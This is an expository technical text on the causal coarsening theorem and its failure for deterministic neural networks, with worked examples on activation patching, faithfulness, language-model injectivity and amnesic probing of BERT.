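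Under these conditions, an observational class can have many members without any coincidence. If two images have the same effect on the behaviour in every hidden state, and also provide the same evidence about the hidden state, the behaviour must be equally likely given either image. The theorem allows such ties and shows that all others are exceptional. The tie between i and j was exceptional, since the images differed in both their effects and their evidence about the coin, and these differences happened to cancel out.

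Chalupka says that the method assumes such coincidences don't occur. He also concedes that their improbability alone doesn't justify this, since in a random draw two parameters are just as unlikely to be exactly equal as two formulas are to balance by chance. Treating the two cases differently is justified by the assumption that nature contains high-level causes, such as the presence of a horizontal bar, that make many parameters equal at once. A researcher who finds that two images predict the behaviour equally well can't tell from that alone whether the match comes from a shared high-level cause or from coincidence.

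### The proof

The proof needs three sets of parameters:

- α(h,i) = P(T=1 | h,i), the probability of the behaviour for each hidden state and image
- β(i,h) = P(i|h), the probability of each image for each hidden state
- γ(h) = P(h), the probability of each hidden state

Chalupka holds α and β fixed and varies only γ. β determines the confounding partition, and α determines the causal partition except on a set of γ with measure zero. The second claim holds because, by the lemma about patch tables, two donors with different rows almost never have the same average.

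Now take two images i and j with different causal effects. The observed probability for i is

P(T=1|i) = Σ_h α(h,i) β(i,h) γ(h) / Σ_h β(i,h) γ(h)

and the formula for j has the same form. Write N for the numerator and D for the denominator. The two images share an observational class only if N(i)/D(i) = N(j)/D(j), which means

N(i) · D(j) − N(j) · D(i) = 0

Each of the four sums is linear in the γ's, so the left-hand side is a polynomial of degree two. Okamoto proved in 1973 that a polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero. A quadratic in one variable, for instance, has at most two roots.

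We still need to find one γ for which the polynomial isn't zero. Chalupka finds one by the method he used for the lemma, but there is a more direct way. Since i and j have different effects, some hidden state h* has α(h*,i) ≠ α(h*,j). If we make h* almost certain, then P(T=1|i) is almost α(h*,i) and P(T=1|j) is almost α(h*,j), so they differ. This direct method works only if h* can produce both images, which is impossible in a deterministic network.

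There are finitely many pairs of images, so the γ's that produce a violation for at least one pair also have measure zero. This holds for every choice of α and β that fits the two partitions, so integrating over these choices in the last step also gives zero.

We can see this in the example with images i, j and k. Keep the same α and β, but let the coin land heads with probability g. Then

P(T=1|i) = 0.2g / (0.1 + 0.3g)
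P(T=1|j) = 0.4

These are equal only if g = 0.5. For any other g between 0 and 1, observation distinguishes the two images.

The theorem excludes exact ties but not near ones. If g is 0.55, the observed probabilities are 0.415 and 0.4, while the effects of painting the images are 0.275 and 0.4. The difference in effect is about eight times the observed difference, but we would need about 8,500 observations of each image for the observed difference to be twice its standard error. Any method that groups images by estimated probabilities would probably put i and j together. This happens for an interval of values of g, which doesn't have measure zero.

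### Three distributions and the faithfulness assumption

Chalupka and colleagues acknowledged in an appendix that exceptions exist, and gave three distributions in which H and T have two values and I has three. In the first, the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one. In the second, the observational partition is a coarsening of the causal one. In the third, neither is a coarsening of the other. The table shows the same three relations with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. The coin is fair, and the images have the same probabilities as above.

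| Distribution | Image | P(T=1) with tails | P(T=1) with heads | P(T=1) when observed | P(T=1) when painted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | i | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| First | j | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| First | k | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Second | i | 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Second | j | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Second | k | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Third | i | 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
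| Third | j | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Third | k | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

In the first distribution, i and j have the same effect, but i predicts the behaviour better because it is evidence of heads. In the second, i and j predict the behaviour equally well but have different effects. In the third, j is grouped with i under observation but with k under intervention.

The theorem is closely related to *faithfulness*, a common assumption in research that infers causes from observational data. A distribution is faithful to a causal graph if its variables are independent only where the graph requires it. Suppose exercise makes people lose weight directly but also increases their appetite, which makes them gain weight. If the two effects cancelled exactly, weight would be independent of exercise even though exercise affects it, and the distribution would be unfaithful. Christopher Meek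 proved in 1995 that almost all distributions compatible with a graph are faithful to it, and Chalupka and colleagues modelled their proof on his.

However, faithfulness doesn't guarantee coarsening. All three distributions in the appendix are faithful, but two of them violate the theorem's conclusion. Faithfulness rules out a tie only when the tie makes T independent of I. A tie between two images does this if they are the only images, but T can still depend on I if a third image predicts something different.

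### One experiment per observational class

The theorem's practical value is that it reduces the number of experiments. Chalupka and colleagues turn it into an algorithm with five steps:

1. Estimate P(T|i) for each image from observational data and group the images into observational classes.
2. Choose one image from each class.
3. Intervene with that image and estimate its effect. If T is whether a neuron fires above some rate, for example, show the image many times and count.
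4. Give every other image in the class the same causal label.
5. Train a classifier to predict the causal label, so that it can sort new images.

In the bars example, four experiments are enough for any number of images. Two give 1/6 and two give 5/6, which reveals the two causal classes. For activation patching, suppose 1,000 donors fall into 20 observational classes and we want to try each donor in 100 contexts. Testing one donor per class would take 2,000 patched runs instead of 100,000, but it risks assigning the wrong effect to the untested donors. In the second distribution in the table, if we tested only i, we would assign its effect of 0.25 to j, whose real effect is 0.4.

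Chalupka and colleagues tested the method on simulated images with bars and random noise. They used the theorem to label the images and trained a small neural network on the labels. A second algorithm used this network to find the smallest change to an image that should switch the causal class, and they checked whether the change worked. At first almost 40 per cent of the changes failed. In each of 20 further rounds, they tested the altered images and added the results to the training data. After these rounds about 6 per cent of the changes failed, and the network had learned to ignore vertical bars. The theorem's labels were therefore a useful start, but the network needed many further experiments to identify the cause reliably. The test was also favourable, since the simulation had the structure that the theorem assumes.

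The coarser the observational partition, the fewer experiments a researcher needs. If every activation is in a class of its own, as is practically the case in a language model, the researcher needs one experiment per activation and the theorem saves none. The researcher could use a probe to group activations with similar predictions, but the theorem covers only activations whose predictions are identical.

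### Continuous outcomes

The original theorem requires an outcome with finitely many values, but many outcomes are continuous, including the logit difference that researchers often use to measure the effect of a patch. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (Huang, Lu and Tolbert, 2025) extends the theorem by dividing the outcome's range into intervals, or *bins*. Two causes are in the same observational class if they give every bin the same probability when observed, and in the same causal class if they do so under intervention. The proof is the one above, with α now giving the probability of each bin, and it again fixes the causal and confounding partitions.

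The guarantee applies only to the partitions that the chosen bins define. If one bin covers all logit differences from 0 to 1, a patch that raises the difference from 0.2 to 0.8 counts as having no effect.

Huang and colleagues tested how much the number of bins matters, using data on changes in participants' income from the National Supported Work programme, a randomised trial of job training in the United States. They first clustered the participants by age, education, treatment and predicted outcome, without binning. Dividing the outcome into 10 bins gave nearly the same result with two clusters, but with four, a cluster that contained only untreated people disappeared. They then tried 13 numbers of bins, from 10 to 435. The cluster reappeared with 218 and 435 bins, but not with the four settings between them. They conclude that more bins make the cluster more likely to appear. Two successes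 in 13 attempts are weak evidence for this, especially since the algorithm's results also vary randomly.

Huang and colleagues also note that the theorem doesn't guarantee a useful partition. If every cause has a slightly different effect, each class in the causal partition has only one member. They use a result about weighted graphs to show that approximate groupings exist in which the average over any large enough part of a group is close to the average over the whole group. But their construction uses the observed probabilities P(y|x), so it doesn't show that the members of a group have similar effects under intervention.

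Outcomes can also be complicated, like a recording of many neurons. Chalupka and colleagues proved a version of the theorem that covers such outcomes as well as causes. Two outcomes belong to the same group if they are equally likely after every intervention, and this grouping is also generally a coarsening of its observational counterpart.

### Does the right grouping depend on the purpose?

Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, accept the theorem but dispute that the causal partition is the grouping we should want. Their example uses invented probabilities for the age at which people die, given an intervention that sets what they smoke.

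| Intervention | Dies before 50 | Dies at 50–69 | Dies at 70–89 | Dies at 90 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 |
| Smokes another brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 |
| Doesn't smoke | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 |

The causal partition puts the two groups of smokers in different classes because their probabilities differ by a few thousandths, which is trivial for most purposes. The method has the opposite problem when it groups outcomes, treating dying before 50 and dying at 90 or later as the same outcome because they are equally likely in every row.

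Kinney and Watson propose adding a utility for each combination of cause and outcome. Two interventions go in the same group if both have the highest expected utility or if neither does. In their example, not smoking has an expected utility of about 1,947, smoking Marlboro 1,772 and smoking other brands 1,729, so the two kinds of smoking form one group. Two outcomes go in the same group if the person values them equally whatever the cause, which separates early death from late death. Kinney and Watson prove a coarsening theorem for causes grouped this way.

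Their rule has its own drawback, because it groups together every option that isn't the best. An intervention slightly worse than not smoking would be grouped with one that killed people immediately. That would matter to someone who wants to know what each option does, though perhaps not to someone who only wants to choose the best one.

Eberhardt's claim that the causal partition identifies "a privileged level of aggregation" is compatible with Chalupka's claim that high-level variables depend on the task. The researcher's purpose determines the choice of T, and once T is fixed, the partition follows from the probabilities. A researcher who cares only about whether a language model refuses a request can define T as refusal and ignore all other differences in the text. But the outputs of two patched runs almost never match exactly, so researchers still have to decide how much difference to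 ignore, and nothing in the network determines that choice.

Kinney and Watson also point out that both coarsening theorems matter only if we accept Lebesgue measure, the ordinary notion of volume, as the distribution over possible models. As with patch tables, a balanced dataset violates this assumption. In the example with images i, j and k, the tie occurs exactly when the coin is fair.

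## Why the theorem does not cover deterministic networks

The causal coarsening theorem allows a measure-zero set of exceptions, and deterministic networks are rare enough that they could all be exceptions. The activation again takes the place of the image I, and the output takes the place of the behaviour T. The hidden variable H is now the whole input text. Each text produces exactly one activation, so P(a|x), the probability of activation a given text x, is always 0 or 1.

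Site A of the sum network has four inputs and four possible activations. If the site were random, each input would have its own probabilities for the four activations. These add up to 1, so there are three free numbers per input and 12 in total. In a deterministic setting, every input gives one activation a probability of 1. There are 4⁴ = 256 such settings, and together they have zero volume in the 12-dimensional space of possible settings. The theorem covers all settings except possibly a set with zero volume, so it would still be true if its conclusion failed at all 256 deterministic settings.

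Language models often choose the next token at random, but the network is still deterministic. The choice comes after the network has computed its activations, and the chosen token then becomes part of the text that determines the next activations.

### What becomes of the proof

In the proof, two activations predict the output equally well only if

N(i) · D(j) − N(j) · D(i) = 0

where each N and D is a sum over hidden states. Suppose text x₁ produces activation a₁, text x₂ produces a₂, and no other text produces either. Each sum then has only one term that isn't zero, and the condition becomes

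P(x₁) · P(x₂) · [P(T=1 | x₁,a₁) − P(T=1 | x₂,a₂)] = 0

The bracket compares the network's ordinary outputs on the two texts. If those outputs are the same, the left-hand side is zero however often each text occurs. The effects of the two activations depend on the network's outputs when we patch them into other texts, and the equation doesn't include those outputs.

The proof needs at least one set of frequencies for which the terms in the equation don't cancel. Chalupka looks for one by finding a positive and a negative term and moving some probability from one hidden state to another. Here both terms are multiplied by the same product, P(x₁) · P(x₂), so they still cancel after the move. Making one hidden state almost certain doesn't work either, because no text can produce both activations.

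If several texts share an activation, a tie between two activations holds no matter how often the texts occur only when all the texts that produce either activation give the same output. If one text gives a different output, making it more common changes the prediction from its activation and breaks the tie.

The example with bars in images nearly has the same problem. Tails on the first coin never produces a vertical bar, so many of the probabilities P(i|h) are 0. Suppose heads on the first coin and a horizontal bar each add 1/2 to the probability of the behaviour. Then an image with only a vertical bar and an image with only a horizontal bar both predict the behaviour with probability 1/2, whatever the odds of the coins. But if the first coin is fair, painting only a vertical bar gives a probability of 1/4, and painting only a horizontal bar gives 3/4. Chalupka and colleagues say that the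 two bars are equally strongly correlated with the behaviour. With fair coins, that is true only in this case. The probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 in the table for that example avoid the tie.

### The parity network

A small change to the sum network makes the theorem's conclusion fail. Site A still stores (u,v), site B still stores v, and the bits have the same probabilities, P(u=1) = 0.5 and P(v=1) = 0.3. The network again takes u from A and v from B, but the output is now

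Y = u XOR v

which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same.

| Activation (u,v) at A | Share of inputs | Y when one observes it | P(Y=1) when one puts it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.35 | 0 | 0.3 |
| (0,1) | 0.15 | 1 | 0.3 |
| (1,0) | 0.35 | 1 | 0.7 |
| (1,1) | 0.15 | 0 | 0.7 |

The observational classes are {(0,0), (1,1)} and {(0,1), (1,0)}. The causal classes are {(0,0), (0,1)} and {(1,0), (1,1)}. Each observational class contains one member of each causal class, so neither partition is a coarsening of the other. The two partitions for the third distribution in the previous section were related in the same way, but only because its coin was fair. The parity network gives these partitions for any P(v=1) strictly between 0 and 1 except 0.5, where the causal partition has a single class.

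The parity network is the sum network with a less detailed output. The sum 2u + v equals 1 or 2 exactly when the bits differ, so Y indicates whether the sum is 1 or 2. The theorem's conclusion held for the full sum only because each activation had its own observational class, which makes the conclusion trivially true. The conclusion fails when the output puts several activations in the same class.

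Running one experiment per observational class also fails here. If we test (0,0) and (0,1), both give 0.3, so we would conclude that A has no effect on the output. If we test (0,0) and (1,0), we find both effects but assign the wrong one to each of (0,1) and (1,1), which together make up 30 per cent of inputs.

We can build a deterministic network with any observational partition and any causal partition we like, so knowing one partition doesn't let us deduce anything about the other. Let sites A and B both record the whole text. If the text at A and the text at B are in the same causal class, the network outputs the name of the observational class that B's text belongs to. Otherwise it outputs "error". On ordinary runs both sites hold the same text, so the output is always the name of that text's observational class. When we patch A, the result depends only on the donor's causal class and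 the context. Donors from different causal classes have different rows in the patch table, because each produces "error" in contexts where the other doesn't. By the lemma about patch tables, their average effects also differ for almost all text frequencies.

### Adding noise to the site

The theorem applies again if the activation is slightly random. Suppose that on a random 1 per cent of runs, we replace the activation at A with one of the four possible activations, each equally likely. Every input can then produce every activation, so no probability P(a|x) is 0.

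Observing (0,0) at B is now slightly weaker evidence that v is 0. The input (0,0) produces this activation with probability 0.9925, and each other input produces it with probability 0.0025, so its total probability is 0.35 · 0.9925 + 0.65 · 0.0025 = 0.349. Inputs with v=1, for which Y is 1, contribute 0.3 · 0.0025 = 0.00075 of that total. Y is therefore 1 on about 0.2 per cent of the runs with this activation.

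| Activation at A | P(Y=1) observed, no noise | P(Y=1) observed, 1% noise | P(Y=1) when put in |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0% | 0.2% | 30% |
| (0,1) | 100% | 98.8% | 30% |
| (1,0) | 100% | 99.8% | 70% |
| (1,1) | 0% | 1.2% | 70% |

All four observed probabilities differ, so there are four observational classes and the causal partition is a coarsening of them. But the probabilities for (0,0) and (1,1) differ by only 1 percentage point when the activations are observed and by 40 when they are patched in. We would need about 610 observations of each activation for the observed difference to be twice its standard error. If noise affected 0.01 per cent of runs, we would need about 61,000 of each.

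Separating the two activations barely lowers a probe's loss. If the probe gives them the same probability, and does the same with (0,1) and (1,0), its average cross-entropy rises by only about 0.002 bits. A penalty on large weights or a limited training set could easily outweigh this difference.

The extra information comes from the runs on which the noise changes the activation. Each of these is a patched run with a random donor, so the data now include a small randomised experiment. Anyone who can add noise to a site can also patch it, and would learn much more by patching it on every run.

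### When every activation has its own class

The parity network outputs a single bit, so many inputs produce the same output. In a language model, two texts are in the same observational class only if the model gives every possible next token exactly the same probability after both. If that never happens, each class again has only one member, and the theorem is true but does not reduce the number of experiments needed.

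Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different texts almost surely produce different activations. "Injective" means that no two inputs give the same result. The theorem concerns the network's final state at the last token, and it has these conditions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, with at least one attention head per layer.
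- The vocabulary and the maximum length of a text are finite.
- Every component is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it around every point. The common activation functions tanh and GELU qualify.
- The initial weights come from a probability distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

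The proof resembles that of the coarsening theorem, but it varies the network's weights instead of the frequencies of hidden states. For two different texts, the squared distance between their final states is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights at which the states differ. If the texts differ in their last token or their length, Nikolaou and colleagues choose weights that make each text's final state equal to its last token's embedding plus its position embedding. Otherwise, they make one attention head copy the first token at which the texts differ to the last position.

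Training could in principle undo this by moving the weights into the exceptional set. Nikolaou and colleagues show that a gradient step can stretch or bend a region of weights but, outside a set of measure zero, can't flatten it to zero volume. Any finite number of training steps, with batches of any size, therefore has zero probability of producing a collision. Someone can still build in a collision, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings.

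Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the researchers also searched for collisions directly. They took 100,000 prompts from sources such as Wikipedia and a collection of Python code, and compared the last-token states of all 5 billion or so pairs in each of six models. They counted any distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. In another test on GPT-2 small and Gemma-3-1B, they took the 10 prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. Rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits, which the theorem doesn't cover, produced none either.

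These results concern activations, while the observational partition depends on outputs. The final step from activations to probabilities can lose information, because softmax gives the same probabilities if we add the same number to every score. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) extend the theorem to cover this step in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They want to show that a hidden system prompt can in theory be identified from a dataset the model generates while following it, which requires different prompts to give different output probabilities. They argue that, under the same conditions, two different inputs give the same probabilities with probability zero.

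The activation at the last position therefore identifies the text, and different texts give different output probabilities, so each activation there forms its own observational class. The evidence that the outputs differ is mainly theoretical, because the searches for collisions compared activations, not outputs. On a real computer, two texts that both make one token nearly certain might give identical stored probabilities.

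Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that injectivity is a sound foundation for both probing and causal analyses. This is reasonable for probing, since injectivity supplies the assumption that Pimentel and colleagues needed to argue that activations hold all the information in the sentence. But injectivity makes it harder to infer causes from ordinary runs, because each activation at the last position occurs with only one context. An activation at an earlier position can occur with several contexts, but only those that share the same text up to that position.

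The theorem's conclusion is trivial when the output is detailed. We could get larger classes by rounding the output probabilities or recording only the most likely token, but then the conclusion is no longer guaranteed, for the same reason as in the parity network. When each activation belongs to one text, a class is the set of texts with the same rounded output or most likely token, and changing how often the texts occur can't split it.

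### Cancelling paths

In the parity network, neither partition refines the other. In other networks, the observational partition can be coarser than the causal one, the reverse of what we would expect from the theorem. For example, let the input be a single bit u, with both values equally likely. Site A stores u, site B stores −u, and the output is their sum.

| Donor at A | Base input u=0 (B holds 0) | Base input u=1 (B holds −1) |
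|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

On ordinary runs the output is always 0, so both activations are in one observational class. But patching in 0 gives 0 or −1, and patching in 1 gives 1 or 0, so there are two causal classes. A probe for u at A would be perfectly accurate, while a probe for the output would always predict 0. A researcher who ran one experiment per observational class would run only one, and would conclude that all activations at A have the same effect.

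Random weights would almost never cancel like this. If the output is w₁u + w₂u, the two paths cancel only when w₁ + w₂ = 0, which is a line in the plane of possible weights. But gradient descent can move the weights directly toward that line. Suppose the correct output is always 0 and the loss on u=1 is the squared error, (w₁ + w₂)². Each step subtracts the same amount from both weights. With a step size of 0.1, each step shrinks their sum to 60 per cent of its previous value. Starting from 0.7 and 0.1, the weights approach 0.3 and −0.3, and after 20 steps their sum is about 0.00003.

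This example also shows that a measure-zero result can still hold after training but matter little in practice. If the starting weights are random, the probability that they cancel exactly after 20 steps is zero, as Nikolaou and colleagues' result would suggest. But by then nearly all the probability lies in a very thin strip around the line, and no probe could tell an output of 0.00003 from 0. With a step size of 0.25 instead, any starting weights reach the line in one step and cancel exactly. Nikolaou and colleagues had to show that gradient steps on a transformer don't collapse regions in this way.

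Training also favours ties like those in the parity network, because it scores the network only on ordinary runs, the diagonal of the patch table. It rewards the network for giving the same output on two texts with the same correct answer, but the loss doesn't directly constrain the output when we patch an activation from one text into the other. For a yes-or-no task with as many "yes" texts as "no" texts, a perfectly trained network has two large observational classes. These ties are not coincidences, but they also don't come from a shared cause at the site. Chalupka assumes such a cause when he sets coincidences aside.

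### Determinism and faithfulness

Researchers who infer causal graphs from observational data encountered these problems long before activation patching was applied to language models. Their methods usually assume faithfulness. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists three ways this assumption can fail, so that two directly connected variables appear independent: XOR-type connections, cancelling paths and deterministic relations. The parity network has an XOR, the cancelling network has cancelling paths, and both are deterministic.

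Determinism alone can mislead an algorithm. In an example from *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023), X causes Y, Y causes Z, and X determines Y completely. The PC algorithm, a standard method, starts by linking all the variables and removes a link whenever two variables are independent given some of the others. X and Z are independent given Y, as the graph implies, so it removes the link between them. But Y and Z are also independent given X, because Y adds no information once X is known. The algorithm therefore removes that link too, and Z appears to have no cause.

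We can read X as the text, Y as the activations of a whole layer and Z as the next token that the model samples. Once we know the text, knowing the activations doesn't help us predict the token any better. An algorithm given only data from ordinary runs could conclude that the activations have no effect on the token, even though the model computes the token's probabilities from them.

Many methods for estimating causal effects without experiments also assume *positivity*: every relevant combination of values has some chance of occurring. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024) examines how this assumption interacts with *functional* variables, whose causes determine their values. Activations are functional, and the missing combinations that rule out adjustment in the sum network violate positivity.

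Treating a group of numbers as one variable can help with part of the problem. In *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation*, Ninad, Wahl and colleagues (2025) recommend testing for links between whole groups of numbers, such as sea temperatures over a grid of locations, instead of between single numbers, because the numbers within a group may have nearly deterministic relations to one another. Probing and patching can also treat an activation, which is a group of numbers, as one variable. But in a network the deterministic relations also hold between groups. In the parity network, the copy of v at A always equals the copy at B, even when A is treated as a single variable.

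Near-violations of faithfulness matter even when exact violations have measure zero. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (Olko, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter condition, λ-strong faithfulness, which requires the correlation between any two connected variables to exceed a threshold λ. For random graphs with only six variables and few links, about half of the distributions met the condition at λ = 0.03 and about 20 per cent at λ = 0.1.

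They then generated 90 datasets from random graphs with five variables, using small neural networks for the relations and adding noise. They fitted neural networks of the same kind and scored every possible graph, so the search could not miss the right one. The method recovered 26 of the 90 graphs with 250 samples, 34 with 2,500 and 35 with 8,000. The datasets that needed 8,000 samples all had an estimated λ below 0.05. These systems were noisy and met the theory's assumptions, but the method still failed on most of them. The parity network with 1 per cent noise has the same problem, because the theorem holds there but the difference it relies on is tiny.

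*Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) argues that cancelling paths are unlikely in a randomly chosen model but very likely in systems shaped by evolution or engineering. In its example, one gene affects a second both directly and through a third that compensates for the change, so the second gene's activity stays stable. Training a network also selects for stable, correct outputs.

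Their solution is to intervene first and use observational data afterwards. They assume that no hidden variable confounds the system, and that changing a variable affects at least the variables it can reach by only one path. To find out whether X₁ affects X₃ directly, they can also intervene on the variables in between. Suppose X₂ = 2X₁ and X₃ = X₁ − 0.5X₂. Intervening only on X₁ never changes X₃, because X₂ also changes and cancels the effect. If we hold X₂ fixed, increasing X₁ by 1 increases X₃ by 1.

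Patching can also miss an effect that another path cancels. In the cancelling network, patching A reveals its effect because B is not downstream of A and keeps its value. If the compensating path ran from A through B, the patched run would recompute B and the output would stay the same. We would then need path patching to hold B fixed. Trained language models compensate for interventions to some extent, so a patch with no effect doesn't prove that the site has no influence on the output.

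### Choosing donors without the guarantee

The observational partition can still help a researcher decide which activations to patch, but one donor per class is not enough, and the simplest safeguard is to test several. In the parity network, 70 per cent of the inputs in the class {(0,0), (1,1)} produce (0,0), and 30 per cent produce (1,1). If we draw ten donors at random from the class, there is about a 3 per cent chance that they all have the same activation. If only 5 per cent of a class had a different effect from the rest, we would need 59 donors for a 95 per cent chance of including one of that 5 per cent.

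In the earlier example with 1,000 donors in 20 observational classes, testing ten donors per class would still take only 20,000 patched runs, a fifth of the number needed to test every donor. Choosing donors whose texts differ as much as possible also helps, since (0,0) and (1,1) give the same output for different reasons. If two donors give different outputs in even one context, their rows must differ, but matching outputs in many contexts only make it more likely that their rows are the same.

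Some relations between the partitions don't depend on measure-zero arguments, so determinism doesn't affect them. The two partitions are the same for a full cut. They are also the same when the activation carries no information about its context and no two activations happen to have the same effect. A researcher can confirm a full cut by checking the wiring. It is harder to confirm that an activation carries no information about its context, because a probe that finds none may be too weak. If a probe does find some, the activation and its context are related, and the researcher should expect the observational classes to differ from the causal ones.

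## Experiments that remove encoded information

Patching swaps one whole activation for another. In *concept removal*, researchers instead edit an activation so that a probe can no longer predict one property from it, while changing the rest as little as possible. If the network then performs worse, it may have been using the property. If its performance stays the same, it may encode the property without using it.

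### Properties a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on datasets in which a property was the same in every example, so it could not help with the task. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From the 392,702 training pairs in MultiNLI, they kept only those in which both main verbs are in the past tense. They made similar datasets, one with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained other models on random samples of the same size, in which the property varied.

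Ravichander and colleagues then trained an MLP probe to predict the property from the models' sentence vectors. For a recurrent network that averages its states over all the words, the probe predicted tense with 82.93 per cent accuracy when tense had varied during the network's training and 82.79 per cent when it had not, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They tested four ways of building the sentence vector on three properties, and holding a property constant during training never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.7 points.

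Much of this information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When the same recurrent network started from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.48 to 61.40 per cent, still above chance. Accuracy was again nearly the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

In an artificial task, Ravichander and colleagues had models judge whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. They inserted a c after the first letter of a random half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states encoded it less, which suggests that a network with spare capacity may keep information because nothing makes the network discard it.

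These experiments show that the models did not need the property, but a model can respond to a property it doesn't need. A model trained only on past-tense sentences might still answer differently when given a present-tense one. To test whether a model responds to a property, researchers have to change the activation and measure the output.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, which learns by predicting words that its trainers have hidden behind a mask symbol. They removed properties with an algorithm called *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP):

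1. Record the activation at a site for many words, and label each one with the property, such as the word's part of speech.
2. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the label.
3. Project the classifier's directions out of every activation, so that the classifier can no longer tell them apart.
4. Fit a new classifier to the edited activations and repeat, until its accuracy on separate data is within one point of always guessing the most frequent label.
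5. Run the rest of the network on the edited activations and measure how often it predicts the right word.

For a single weight vector w, the projection in step 3 is

a′ = a − (w·a / w·w) w

If w is (1,1) and a is (3,1), then w·a is 4 and w·w is 2, so a′ is (3,1) − 2·(1,1) = (1,−1), and w·a′ is 0. After the same step is applied to every activation, they all get the same score from that classifier. Another direction may still predict the property, so the steps repeat. Each round can remove as many directions as there are labels, so the activations can lose the most directions when the property has many labels.

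In their first experiment, Elazar and colleagues edited BERT's final layer, where each activation has 768 numbers. BERT's input included the words it had to predict, and its accuracy before editing was 94.12 per cent on the data for the first three properties below and 94.00 per cent on the data for the others. A dependency label names a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, and a named-entity label marks names of people, places and so on. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

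| Property | Directions removed | Most frequent label | Probe accuracy | Words right after removing the property | Words right after removing random directions | Words right after restoring the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 11.44 | 76.00 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 13.22 | 89.50 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 31.76 | 92.34 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
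| Named entity | 133 | 86.09 | 93.53 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.25 | 85.12 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 58.51 | 83.09 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

A probe can find the start of a phrase from BERT's activations with 85 per cent accuracy, yet word prediction improved slightly when Elazar and colleagues removed that information. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points. BERT predicts each word only from the final activation at that word's position, so no other path could have supplied the missing information. The probe and the intervention give different results for phrase boundaries because the activation records information about the input that the output layer doesn't need.

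Removing random directions tests whether any edit of that size would do the same damage. For the 12 tags, removing 264 random directions lowered accuracy by only 4.5 points. But for dependency labels, removing 738 random directions out of 768 lowered accuracy to 12.31 per cent, so most of the 87-point drop comes from the size of the edit.

In the other control, Elazar and colleagues attached 32 extra numbers encoding the correct label to each edited activation and trained the output layer to use them. If the edit removed only the named property, accuracy should recover. It recovered fully for the 12 tags but not for dependency labels, and Elazar and colleagues infer that removing those labels also removed unrelated features. The original 94 per cent is too low a target, because adding the labels to unedited activations raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points. By that standard, accuracy did not fully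 recover for the 45 tags either.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not track importance. Over six properties, they report a rank correlation of about 0.09, with a p-value of 0.871. But using the figures in their table, the correlation is about 0.58 if we instead measure importance by the gap between removing the property and removing random directions. Six properties are too few to settle which figure is closer to the truth. Phrase boundaries are better evidence for their conclusion, because a probe predicts them well and removing them does not hurt the model's performance.

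### Masked words and earlier layers

BERT is trained to predict masked words, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the target word masked. Accuracy before editing was then about 57 per cent. Removing information about the 12 tags lowered it to 33.28 per cent, compared with 54.55 per cent for removing random directions. For dependency labels, the procedure removed 820 directions, which is more than the number of dimensions in the activation, so accuracy fell to 4.67 per cent both when it removed the property and when it removed random directions.

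Accuracy fell most on function words. Without the 12 tags, it dropped from 78 to 4 per cent on conjunctions and from 82 to 17 on determiners, such as "the" and "a", but only from 43 to 34 on nouns. In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 3,982 times, up from 200. We would expect these errors from a network that has lost information about which kind of word belongs in the gap, so they are stronger evidence than the overall drop in accuracy that the edit removed part of speech.

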